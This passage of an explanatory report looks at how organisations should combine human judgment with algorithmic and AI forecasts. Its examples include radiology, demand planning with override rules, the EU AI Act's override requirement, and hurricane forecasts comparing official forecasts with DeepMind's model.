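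The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis relative to a radiologist's time, valued at $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Many more patients would benefit from having a radiologist use the AI's prediction if radiologists combined it correctly with their own evidence.

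This division sorts cases using only the AI's prediction, so nobody checks the cases in which the AI is confident but wrong for lack of a decisive fact. People can contribute the most in these broken-leg cases. The radiologists' results show that removing people from the cases where the AI is confident helps on average, but a hospital might still want someone to read the clinical history for facts that would change the diagnosis. The calculation also treats one disease at a time and assumes that radiologists would read X-rays the same way if they knew they were seeing only the difficult ones.

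The fact-checking experiment tested this kind of division directly. The researchers first measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence, then used the results to predict the accuracy of five arrangements on new cases. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy. In the most accurate arrangement, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest with its assessment in view. Accuracy was about the same when the assessment was hidden from people in those cases.

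But when fact-checkers had to make every decision themselves, seeing the AI's assessment clearly helped them, whereas it did not clearly help the radiologists. A simple three-level signal, like a traffic light, helped about as much as an exact probability. The fact-checkers were untrained members of the public, so they may have had less knowledge of their own to confuse with the AI's information.

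An organisation could also make the two sources easier to combine. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring, who worked on both studies, suggested training people to reason about probabilities, or training AI tools to focus on information people don't already use. If a tool used only the parts of an X-ray that radiologists tend to neglect, radiologists would be nearly right to treat its prediction as separate evidence. The tool might be less accurate on its own but more useful to them. This fits the theory of Amin and colleagues, in which the benefit of an AI's advice depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

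### From online participants to experts

The participants in the demand experiments forecast sales of invented products and received their private information ready to use. At work, a planner first has to notice that a fact matters and then guess how large its effect will be, but may have years of experience with the product to draw on. The sizes of the effects also depend on the experimental design, so a company should not expect a 34% reduction in error from giving its planners the same advice.

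The basic mistake probably carries over. The radiologists also failed to separate what they knew from what the model had already used, though their mistake was not identical to naive advice weighting. They were professionals whose readings were about as accurate as the original ones at Stanford, and around 60% had used AI tools before. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

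The remedies are less certain to carry over. The radiologists were told that the AI used only the X-ray, and they still double-counted, although this kind of information had helped the online forecasters. In the demand experiments, people could easily set their private information apart from everything else, but a radiologist can't easily separate an impression of the X-ray from the X-ray itself. The radiologists might have done even worse if they hadn't been told what the AI used, but all of them were told, so the study can't show this. It also doesn't show what effect months of practice with feedback would have.

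Experts at work may also override an algorithm to look skilled, a motive that anonymous participants lack. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models this motive. Suppose skilled workers predict correctly 80% of the time, the algorithm 70% and less skilled workers 60%. The company does best if skilled workers use their own judgment and the others follow the algorithm. But then only skilled workers would override it, so any override, even a wrong one, would make a worker look skilled, and less skilled workers would start overriding too. In the model, they do so some of the time, and more often when the algorithm is less accurate, because overriding it is then less risky.

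The model is theoretical, but Weitzner points to a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. If workers override for this reason, warning labels and lessons in probability will not stop them, because they already know the algorithm is more likely to be right.

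## Procedures that keep good overrides and screen out bad ones

Warnings and lists of features help people notice when they know more than a model, but people still have to work out the final number themselves. An organisation can do part of that work by asking them a different question or correcting their answers. It can also limit which overrides it accepts.

### Ask for the adjustment instead of a second forecast

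Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking people how much a model's forecast should change to account for information that they have and the model doesn't use. They call the answer the private information adjustment. The bakery manager would give this adjustment instead of the usual estimate of how many loaves she expects to sell. Her adjustment becomes an input to the algorithm, so it can improve the final prediction even if she forecasts worse than the model overall.

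The narrower question works better because people make random errors. To forecast total sales, the manager has to estimate both sales on an ordinary Saturday and the effect of the street market. If the company subtracts the model's forecast from her answer, the difference includes both what she knows about the market and her errors about ordinary Saturdays, which the model already predicts well.

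Suppose the missing effect has a standard deviation of 20 loaves, so the model's avoidable squared error is 400. The manager's random error is 15 loaves when she judges ordinary sales and 10 when she judges the effect of special events. If the company shrinks her answers by the best multiplier, asking for her complete forecasts reduces the avoidable error to about 179, and asking for her private information adjustments reduces it to 80. The two questions would do equally well if she judged ordinary sales with perfect consistency, and almost equally well if she were very erratic about special events. For example, if her random error for special events were 30 loaves, the avoidable error would be 295 with complete forecasts and 277 with adjustments.

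Ibrahim and colleagues proved these patterns for simplified models of a forecaster, and their experiments with students and online workers supported them. Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly found that people forecast better when they focus on their private information, although their participants made the final forecast themselves.

The question assumes that people know what the model uses. Telling them may be enough to prevent some needless changes. In an experiment in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who could see how the forecast was built adjusted fewer forecasts, though average accuracy did not change significantly. The question is also harder to answer in some jobs than in others, and radiologists would struggle with it because they look at the same image as the AI.

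Asking managers only how much to adjust a forecast for their private information can also hide errors. If someone has typed last Saturday's sales as 12 instead of 120, a manager with no private information about next Saturday should answer zero. If she gave a complete forecast instead, it would differ so much from the model's that somebody would probably look into it. A company that asks only for adjustments therefore needs another way for staff to report a forecast that looks absurd.

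### Correct adjustments with past data

To find out how much of each adjustment to use, a company can run a regression on past data, which finds the weights on the model's forecast and on the planner's adjustment that best predict actual sales. Fildes and colleagues did this for the four British companies, separately for raised and lowered forecasts. For the three manufacturers together, the results were

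raised: 0.987 × model's forecast + 0.450 × adjustment

lowered: 0.995 × model's forecast + 0.989 × adjustment

Suppose the model forecasts sales of 600 units. If a planner raises this to 800, the corrected forecast is 592 + 90 = 682. If the planner lowers it to 400, the corrected forecast is 597 − 198 = 399. The company should use less than half of the 200-unit increase and nearly all of the 200-unit reduction.

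A much older rule of thumb, "50% model + 50% manager", needs no regression. Blattberg and Hoch (1990) assessed it in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, a study of five business forecasting problems. They also found that a combination of model and manager always predicted better than either alone. On average, the combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for, was 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two, a gain of 16%.

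Averaging works best when the two forecasts are independent, but a planner who adjusts a forecast has already seen the model's figure. The 50/50 rule halves every adjustment. In the example, it gives 700 for the increase, close to the fitted forecast of 682, but 500 for the reduction, about 100 units from its fitted forecast.

Fildes and colleagues tested both methods on later forecasts that they had not used to estimate the weights. The table shows the mean percentage errors.

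| Forecasts | Model alone | Planner | 50/50 blend | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

The fitted weights did better than the planners in every row. For the manufacturers' raised forecasts, though, they did little more than remove the error the planners had added, since the model alone had about the same mean error. The median error did improve, from 21.0% for the model to 18.9%. Some of the retailer's larger gains probably came from correcting the model. The fitted weights on the model's forecast were only 0.86 and 0.91, which suggests that the model tended to forecast too high in these cases. Percentage errors also favour lower forecasts.

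The blend's mean error of 49.3% for the manufacturers' lowered forecasts seems too high. If all the figures cover the same cases, averaging two forecasts can't produce a mean error above the average of their two mean errors, which is 41.2% here. The researchers trimmed extreme errors, which may explain the discrepancy. Halving good reductions is still a bad idea, but it probably adds less error than the table suggests.

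More recent work supports correction in general. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a bias-removal procedure improved the adjusted forecasts in their collection of about 147,000. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were good at choosing the direction of an adjustment and at judging the size of reductions, but poor at judging the size of increases. The paper's method uses these strengths and involves planners as little as possible. It was about as accurate as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it cut planning time by 38%. So a planner who reports only that sales will be unusually high can still contribute a lot.

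Fildes and colleagues warn that planners who know their forecasts will be corrected may put in less effort, or distort their figures to get the forecast they want. With the manufacturers' weights, a planner who wanted a final forecast of 800 would have to enter about 1,062. If many planners did this, the next regression would give adjustments a lower weight, and planners would have to exaggerate further. Biases can also change for other reasons, such as training, and then the old weights no longer fit.

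The formula also handles broken-leg cases badly, because its weights reflect a typical adjustment. If a customer has signed an order for 200 extra units, the planner is right to add 200, and a formula that reduces the adjustment to 90 discards good information. The company could exempt confirmed quantities like this one, or estimate separate weights for different kinds of reasons.

### Restrict which overrides people can make

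Blocking a decisive override sacrifices much more accuracy than blocking one based on a vague impression. For the forecaster who adjusted in both quiet weeks and event weeks, one event-week adjustment reduced squared error about as much as 57 quiet-week adjustments increased it. A rule that blocks both kinds therefore reduces squared error only if it stops more than about 57 quiet-week adjustments for each event-week adjustment.

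Limits on the size of overrides are easy to enforce. Banning small adjustments saves time and still allows the larger, more decisive ones. But in Fildes and colleagues' test, the ban increased the manufacturers' mean error from 42.5% to 45.1% for raised forecasts and from 29.8% to 36.0% for lowered ones.

Capping the size of overrides would stop the wild guesses that did the most harm at the household products company, but it would also limit the overrides that matter most. If the street market raises demand by 30 loaves and the manager may add only 10, she gets just over half of the possible reduction in squared error. With a limit of ten percentage points, Meehl's sociologist could lower the professor's chance of going to the cinema only from 0.84 to 0.74, even though the professor is in a hip cast.

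Because planners judge reductions to sales forecasts better than increases, a company could also accept reductions freely and check large increases. This rule doesn't carry over to other decisions. Zalando's managers could only lower prices, and many of their discounts still lost money.

Limiting overrides to certain types of case concentrates people's effort where the model is weak or the stakes are high. In *A planner centric approach*, Van Hove (2024) sees little need to adjust forecasts for less important products, or for important ones that are easy to forecast. The food company Kraft Heinz tracks the share of computer forecasts that its planners leave alone. That could discourage pointless changes, but if managers made it a target, planners might also leave alone forecasts that need changing, such as the one for the week of the street market. For decisions about people, Alur and colleagues'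 method can identify groups of cases in which human judgment adds something to the models.

A list of permitted cases will be incomplete because nobody can foresee every broken-leg case. But banning all overrides can reduce profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* found in a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts stores that letting merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profit by an average of 4.92% over full automation. By contrast, merchants at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability when they could veto a tool's decisions about which parts to drop. This may be because changing an input lets people add what they know while the algorithm still works out the stock. But the two experiments concerned different decisions, so they don't test this explanation directly.

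Restricting overrides to people with a good record makes sense in principle, since skill varies a lot and the better bail judges did outperform the tool, but it takes many cases to tell who is good. If a planner moves forecasts in the right direction 60% of the time, it takes about 100 adjustments to distinguish that record clearly from the 50% expected from guessing. Few people make 100 large adjustments a year, and their results on small ones may be a poor guide to how they would handle a rare event.

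### Reasons not to ban overrides altogether

People may refuse to use a model if they can't change its predictions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict 20 high school students' rankings on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, and they knew that the model was off by 17.5 points on average. When they had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, only 32% chose it. When they could change each prediction by up to 10 points, 76% chose it. When they could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount, 73% chose it.

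In a second experiment, with 816 people online, even a very tight limit on changes led more people to use the model. Only 47% of participants chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to 10 points or up to 5, and 68% when the limit was 2. In both experiments, people who could make changes predicted more accurately on average than those who could not, because more of them used the model.

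Changes this small can do little harm. A change of at most 2 points that is unrelated to the model's errors adds at most 4 to the mean squared error, which is at least 306 for a model that is off by 17.5 points on average. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied and more willing to use a model again. The book chapter *Human judgment* describes a related result from 2002, in which people accepted software's forecasts more readily if they could choose among several models.

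The participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, so they had no private information. The experiments therefore give a reason to allow harmless adjustments but no evidence that people's adjustments are useful. Allowing adjustments helps most where staff are free to ignore the model. If the company uses the model's forecast by default, there is less reluctance to overcome, and thousands of harmless changes still take up staff time.

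The law may also require an organisation to allow overrides. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. A forecast of bread sales would not normally count as high-risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

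This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

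The Act requires that people be able to override an algorithm, but doesn't require them to do so often. An employer could probably still ask for a written reason or a second opinion for an override, but a rule that made a hiring score final would be much harder to defend.

### Ask for reasons, check them and review the results

Asking planners to give a reason for each override makes careless overrides more trouble without blocking any. The software at three of the four British companies had space for notes, but planners used it only occasionally. When Fildes and colleagues asked about past adjustments, the notes did not help planners explain them. The researchers recommend a standard list of reasons. They think this might discourage small adjustments based on unreliable information, and that estimating each influence separately would make double counting less likely.

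This recommendation is sensible, but it rests mainly on observations of a few companies, not on a trial in a working business. People can also choose whichever reason gets them past the screen. Some useful knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how a caller sounded to a hotline worker. Strictly requiring documented reasons would block some overrides based on such knowledge, while allowing an override from a planner who has a plausible story about a celebrity promotion.

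The evidence on second approvals is no stronger. The Allegheny County hotline required a supervisor's approval to screen out flagged reports and still screened out about a third of them, but the study did not compare it with a similar hotline that had no such rule. An approval rule also makes it easier to follow the model than to challenge it, even when the model is wrong, so the few families whom the tool flagged by mistake may have been investigated more often.

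A second person can contribute more by making a separate estimate than by approving the first. Psychologist Nigel Harvey advises having more than one person estimate the size of an adjustment in *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, published in Foresight. Averaging the estimates reduces random error but does not reduce a bias that people share, such as optimism about promotions.

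For the forecaster in the earlier example, averaging estimates with an equally skilled colleague whose random errors are independent would reduce the harm from adjusting in quiet weeks from 104 to about 54, so not adjusting would still be better. In event weeks, averaging would add only 50 to a gain of nearly 6,000. But if the random error in event weeks were half as large as the missing effect, averaging would reduce squared error by about 760 more than a single estimate would. Second opinions are therefore most useful for large events whose effect is hard to judge.

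A person reviewing an override also needs to know the facts of the case, but may not have time to read the whole file. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, suggest having an algorithm pick out a few important facts instead of giving a prediction. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the loss from poor judgments by more than half compared with always showing the same facts, and also did better than showing all 43. The simulation used mathematical models of people, though, so real reviewers may respond differently.

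Reviews should cover many overrides at once, because even a perfect adjustment often turns out by chance to be in the wrong direction. Harvey recommends keeping records that show people whether their past adjustments were too large or too small. Where a company can't observe what would have happened without an override, it can sometimes block a random selection of overrides, as Zalando did. A shop can do this with discounts at little risk, but a hospital can't do it with doctors' warnings about patients.

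### Build recurring reasons into the model

Recorded reasons also show what information to add to the model. If the manager writes "street market" every few weeks, a statistician can add the market dates to the sales model. If each market adds about the same number of loaves, four past markets are enough to estimate the increase to within about 10 loaves, as with the longer opening hours. That is slightly better than the forecaster's typical error of 11 in the earlier example.

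At the household products company, adding the promotion calendar was enough for a model to outperform the planners. After such a change, staff need to stop estimating the usual effect of a promotion and look only for what is different about the current one.

Staff will keep adjusting for factors the model now covers unless somebody tells them what has changed. The planners KLU describes, who added too much for weather and discounts, were making adjustments that might have been useful with an older model. The company also has to re-estimate any weights it applies to adjustments. If most past increases were for promotions and the model now predicts promotions itself, the old weights are a poor guide to how far to trust the next increase.

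## Weather forecasters, and what happens as models improve

Adding the market dates to the bakery's model improves its forecasts and leaves the manager with less to contribute. Weather forecasting shows what happens when models keep improving for decades. Weather services keep both the models' output and the official forecasts that people make from it, and score both against the actual weather. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page, for example, has the errors of official Atlantic forecasts back to 1970. Selective labels aren't a problem, because a hurricane takes the same path whatever anyone forecasts.

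### What a forecaster adds

Traditional weather models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Newer AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. Both kinds make recurring mistakes that a forecaster can learn to expect. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that AI models still underestimated the winds in tropical cyclones (hurricanes and similar storms) after further training on the data that weather services use in daily operations.

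Forecasters may also have newer observations than the model. The hurricane center publishes its forecast from 12:00 conditions at 15:00, but the main American model's 12:00 run isn't ready until about 16:00, so forecasters have to use the 06:00 run, which a program shifts to match the storm's position at 12:00. By then an aircraft or satellite may have shown that the storm's structure has changed.

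Local terrain also matters, since a model that divides the country into large squares can miss that one side of a mountain gets much more rain than the other. And when models disagree, a forecaster can choose between them. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (Azizi, Tam and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from a July 2013 forecast discussion. The forecaster expected Tropical Storm Dorian to weaken less than some models predicted, so the official track leaned towards the three models that moved the storm more slowly.

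### Rain and temperature

Forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center issue national forecasts after looking at several models. Novak, Bailey and colleagues compared these forecasts with the models' own in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014). For rain, they used the threat score, which is the number of correct forecasts of an event divided by the number of times it was forecast, happened or both. If forecasters predict an inch of rain in ten places, and it falls in five of those and in five others, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

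In predicting an inch of rain within the next day, forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than two American models over two decades. Both models improved a great deal in that time. The Global Forecast System's score, for example, rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At that rate, it would have needed about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' 2012 score, almost as long as the 14 years a similar calculation gave for 2001. So the forecasters kept their lead, but mostly by starting from better models, since their yearly scores closely tracked the models' (with correlations of about 0.9).

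The forecasters beat the better model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), by only 5% to 15%, but this margin nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012. Novak and colleagues, who worked at the same center as the forecasters, attributed the increase partly to a policy of starting from the best guidance and changing it only when confidence was high.

A forecaster who sees several models should beat any one of them, though, so it is fairer to compare the forecaster with a program that also uses several. The center had one that combined the models, corrected their usual errors and adjusted the result for terrain. Its forecasts were ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline. In 2012 the forecasters were no better than this program at predicting either one inch of rain or three, although people often expect human judgment to help most with extreme weather.

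The results for temperature were similar. The forecasters' predictions of daily highs three to seven days ahead had errors 7% to 9% smaller than those of a statistically corrected American model that came out eight hours earlier. Their errors were still 4% to 5% smaller than those of the model's next version, which came out four hours after their own forecast, so newer information explains only part of their advantage. As with sales forecasts, large changes helped more than small ones. Changes of more than 8°F (4.4°C) reduced the model's error by about 15%, while small changes reduced it by about 5%. But a corrected average of many runs of the European model was more accurate than the forecasters five to seven days ahead.

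The correction was very simple. For each place, the program kept a running estimate of the model's bias, B, and updated it with the latest error:

new B = 0.98 × old B + 0.02 × latest error

It then subtracted B from the next forecast. Suppose the model suddenly becomes 3 degrees too cold in one valley. If the program updates B once a day, it takes about 34 days to correct half of the error. A forecaster who notices the problem in the first week therefore has an advantage for a month or two. After that, the program makes most of the correction by itself, and does so for every place in the country.

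### The 2025 hurricane season

In 2025 the National Hurricane Center used AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, in its daily work for the first time. The center scores its forecasts after each season. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives average errors for the official forecasts and the models on the same set of cases. Position errors are in nautical miles (1.85 km each) and wind speed errors are in knots.

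| Average error, 2025 | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position, official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic position, DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific position, official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific position, DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind, official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
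| Atlantic wind, DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

Forecasters no longer beat the best single model at predicting where a storm will go. Cangialosi and colleagues call DeepMind's lead in the Atlantic slight, but its error there at three days was 18% smaller than the official forecast's. In the eastern Pacific, its error at four days was 27% smaller. These results conflict with the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, in which Hogsett says that over many storms the official forecast surpasses any individual model. For Atlantic tracks from 2023 to 2025, the official forecast did beat the older models, but that comparison excludes DeepMind's.

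Forecasters did better on wind speed. They roughly matched DeepMind's model in the Atlantic and clearly beat it in the eastern Pacific, although a specialised American hurricane model beat both at four and five days there. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts also caught more episodes of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day, than the models did, and had a higher threat score. DeepMind's model was available for only part of the 2025 season.

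One season is a small sample, since the 103 three-day forecasts in the Atlantic comparison come from at most 11 named storms. The best of a dozen models in a given year has probably also been a little lucky, and forecasters could not have known in June 2025 that this model would do best.

### Did using DeepMind's model improve the official forecast?

An AI model probably helped forecasters at the National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that the forecasters said the model made them more confident in that prediction about three days before the storm hit Jamaica. They had never before forecast that a new Category 1 hurricane would reach Category 5. But this is one storm, and Hogsett says that traditional models did better on others.

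The season's averages also suggest that forecasters gained from considering DeepMind's model. The center's consensus aids are programs that combine several models. The best known, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects its bias. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, the center added DeepMind's model to some of these aids only in 2026. In 2025, then, forecasters could take it into account, but the aids apparently could not. From 2023 to 2025, official track forecasts in the Atlantic were about as good as HCCA's. In 2025 alone, their average error at three days was 81.4 miles, compared with 87.4 for HCCA and 66.5 for DeepMind's model.

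We would expect this if forecasters moved part of the way from the usual consensus towards the new model. That would have improved their forecasts, but in hindsight moving further would have improved them more. No trial compared forecasters with and without the model, so other explanations are possible. For instance, track errors in the eastern Pacific were the lowest on record at most lead times, but the storms there were also easier than usual to predict.

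### The 2026 season so far

The figures for 2026 are still preliminary, since the center did not publish its verification of the 2025 season until the following March. James Franklin, a former branch head at the center, calculated forecast errors up to 6 September. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's track forecasts were again better than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. DeepMind's wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

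These figures come mostly from the Pacific, which had a record season, while the Atlantic had ten named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records*. Isaias came in October, so Franklin's figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. Still, DeepMind led for a second year, which makes luck a much less likely explanation for its lead in 2025.

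### How private information moves into the model

Programs now do part of the work behind each of the forecaster's four advantages. Bias correction handles habitual errors, detailed rainfall maps account for terrain, and consensus aids choose among models. AI models run in minutes rather than hours. If new observations reach them promptly, that speed could remove much of the delay that let forecasters see newer observations than the model had used.

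The latest example is a correction for AI forecasts that make winds too weak. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second machine-learning system that learns the errors ECMWF's AI weather model tends to make and corrects them. In tests on 2025 storms that were not in its training data, it was about as good as the leading models. Local 10 reports that the correction cut the error in wind forecasts to a third of its previous size. But so far it works only on single runs of the model. Forecasters mostly use large sets of runs with slightly different starting conditions, and for those they still have to remember that the winds are too weak.

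When a model improves, a person's adjustments can start making its forecasts worse even if her skill hasn't changed. Suppose V, the model's avoidable squared error, is 400 at the bakery, of which 300 comes from street markets and 100 from other things the manager knows, and her own squared error is 125. Her adjustments reduce squared error by 400 − 125 = 275. Once the model has the market dates, V falls to 100. If she stops adjusting for markets but her own squared error is still 125, her adjustments increase squared error by 25. If nobody tells her about the change and she keeps adding loaves for markets, they increase it by 325.

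The forecaster's own error might shrink too, since she has one less thing to estimate. But as a model improves, her adjustments generally have to be more precise or more selective to help. If she keeps working the same way, she can start to make forecasts worse, even after years of improving them.

### Models that read about coming events

Until recently, a forecasting model could use a fact only if somebody had turned it into a column of numbers. Somebody had to do this for the promotion calendar, and a street market that opens once would never have been worth the effort. Large language models can read a sentence about the market, so they can use even a rare fact if somebody writes it down.

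*LEAF* (2026) tested forecasting with news of events, and the news improved predictions of events for every language model tested. The commercial models that read it also predicted trends in weather, electricity and share prices better than methods that used only past data. Models with stronger general abilities tended to forecast better, so newer ones may well gain more. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tested forecasts for cases in which someone knows in advance that a factor affecting the outcome will change. Language models did better than specialised forecasting models that can take such factors into account, even when the factor took a value it had never had before, a situation that resembles a broken-leg case.

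*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026), however, argues that language models are unreliable with numerical series, and uses them only to interpret text while a specialised model generates the possible forecasts. Some of the evidence it cites is from 2024, and the newer benchmark results count against this claim. The source of the text is a more lasting concern. For the dataset in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026), a language model that had seen the future values wrote the descriptions, and the researchers kept only those that improved a forecast. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can use good information, but a manager's notes will often be vague, late or irrelevant. These results also compare models with each other, not with a human planner who has the same text.

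Azizi and colleagues used real text by experts. Hurricane forecasters publish a discussion with each forecast, explaining what they have seen and how they weighed the models. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how a storm's wind speed would change over 24 hours from 13 measurements, such as its current wind speed and the humidity around it. When they also gave it the discussions, its average error for 66 storms from 2022 and 2023 fell from 9.89 to 8.90 knots (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 0.32 to 1.70).

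The text therefore seems to convey some of the forecasters' knowledge, but it is hard to tell how much of that knowledge is judgment. The discussions came out at least three hours after the measurements, and they include summaries of observations and other models. The researchers removed the table with the official forecast, but the remaining text sometimes repeats it, so the network may partly have learned to copy the forecasters. The forecasters were still more accurate than the network on the cases where both made a forecast, with an average error of 7.69 knots against 8.97. The network also relies on discussions that would no longer be written if the center stopped employing forecasters.

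### What people may still know

People keep an advantage when they know something that has not yet been recorded. Dan Brown, who heads the hurricane center's operations, told The Straits Times that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Faster data feeds could change that. At the bakery, the manager's advantage lasts only until she types a note about the market. She would still have to hear about the market first, but the model might then estimate its effect better than she could. Some knowledge will be harder to pass on, such as the urgency in a customer's voice.

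Even a better model can still be wrong if its input data are wrong. *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026) instructs language models to treat an empty entry as missing data, not as zero. That instruction would not have helped with the false zeros at the Allegheny County hotline, though a model that was also given the original case notes might have detected them. A person with a separate source of facts is still a useful check, and weather forecasters do something similar when they discard a model run that contains a spurious cyclone.

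Forecasters may also have a goal that the model leaves out. The hurricane center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a track that jumps every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate on average but swung back and forth, while the official forecast moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. Part of DeepMind's lead in the tables may therefore come from the center's choice to favor steadiness. A program could also produce steadier forecasts, for example by moving only halfway towards each new model run, but people would have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

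How well people use these remaining advantages may depend on practice. Novak and colleagues cite the meteorologist Lance Bosart's warning that forecasters who do less of the forecasting themselves may lose the ability to recognise when to depart from a model. They recommend training forecasters in the weaknesses of the best guidance and quickly showing them whether their changes improved on it. The newer Allegheny workers' success in handling wrong scores is mildly reassuring. But those workers still looked up families' records themselves, and a forecaster who only approves a model's output would not get that practice.
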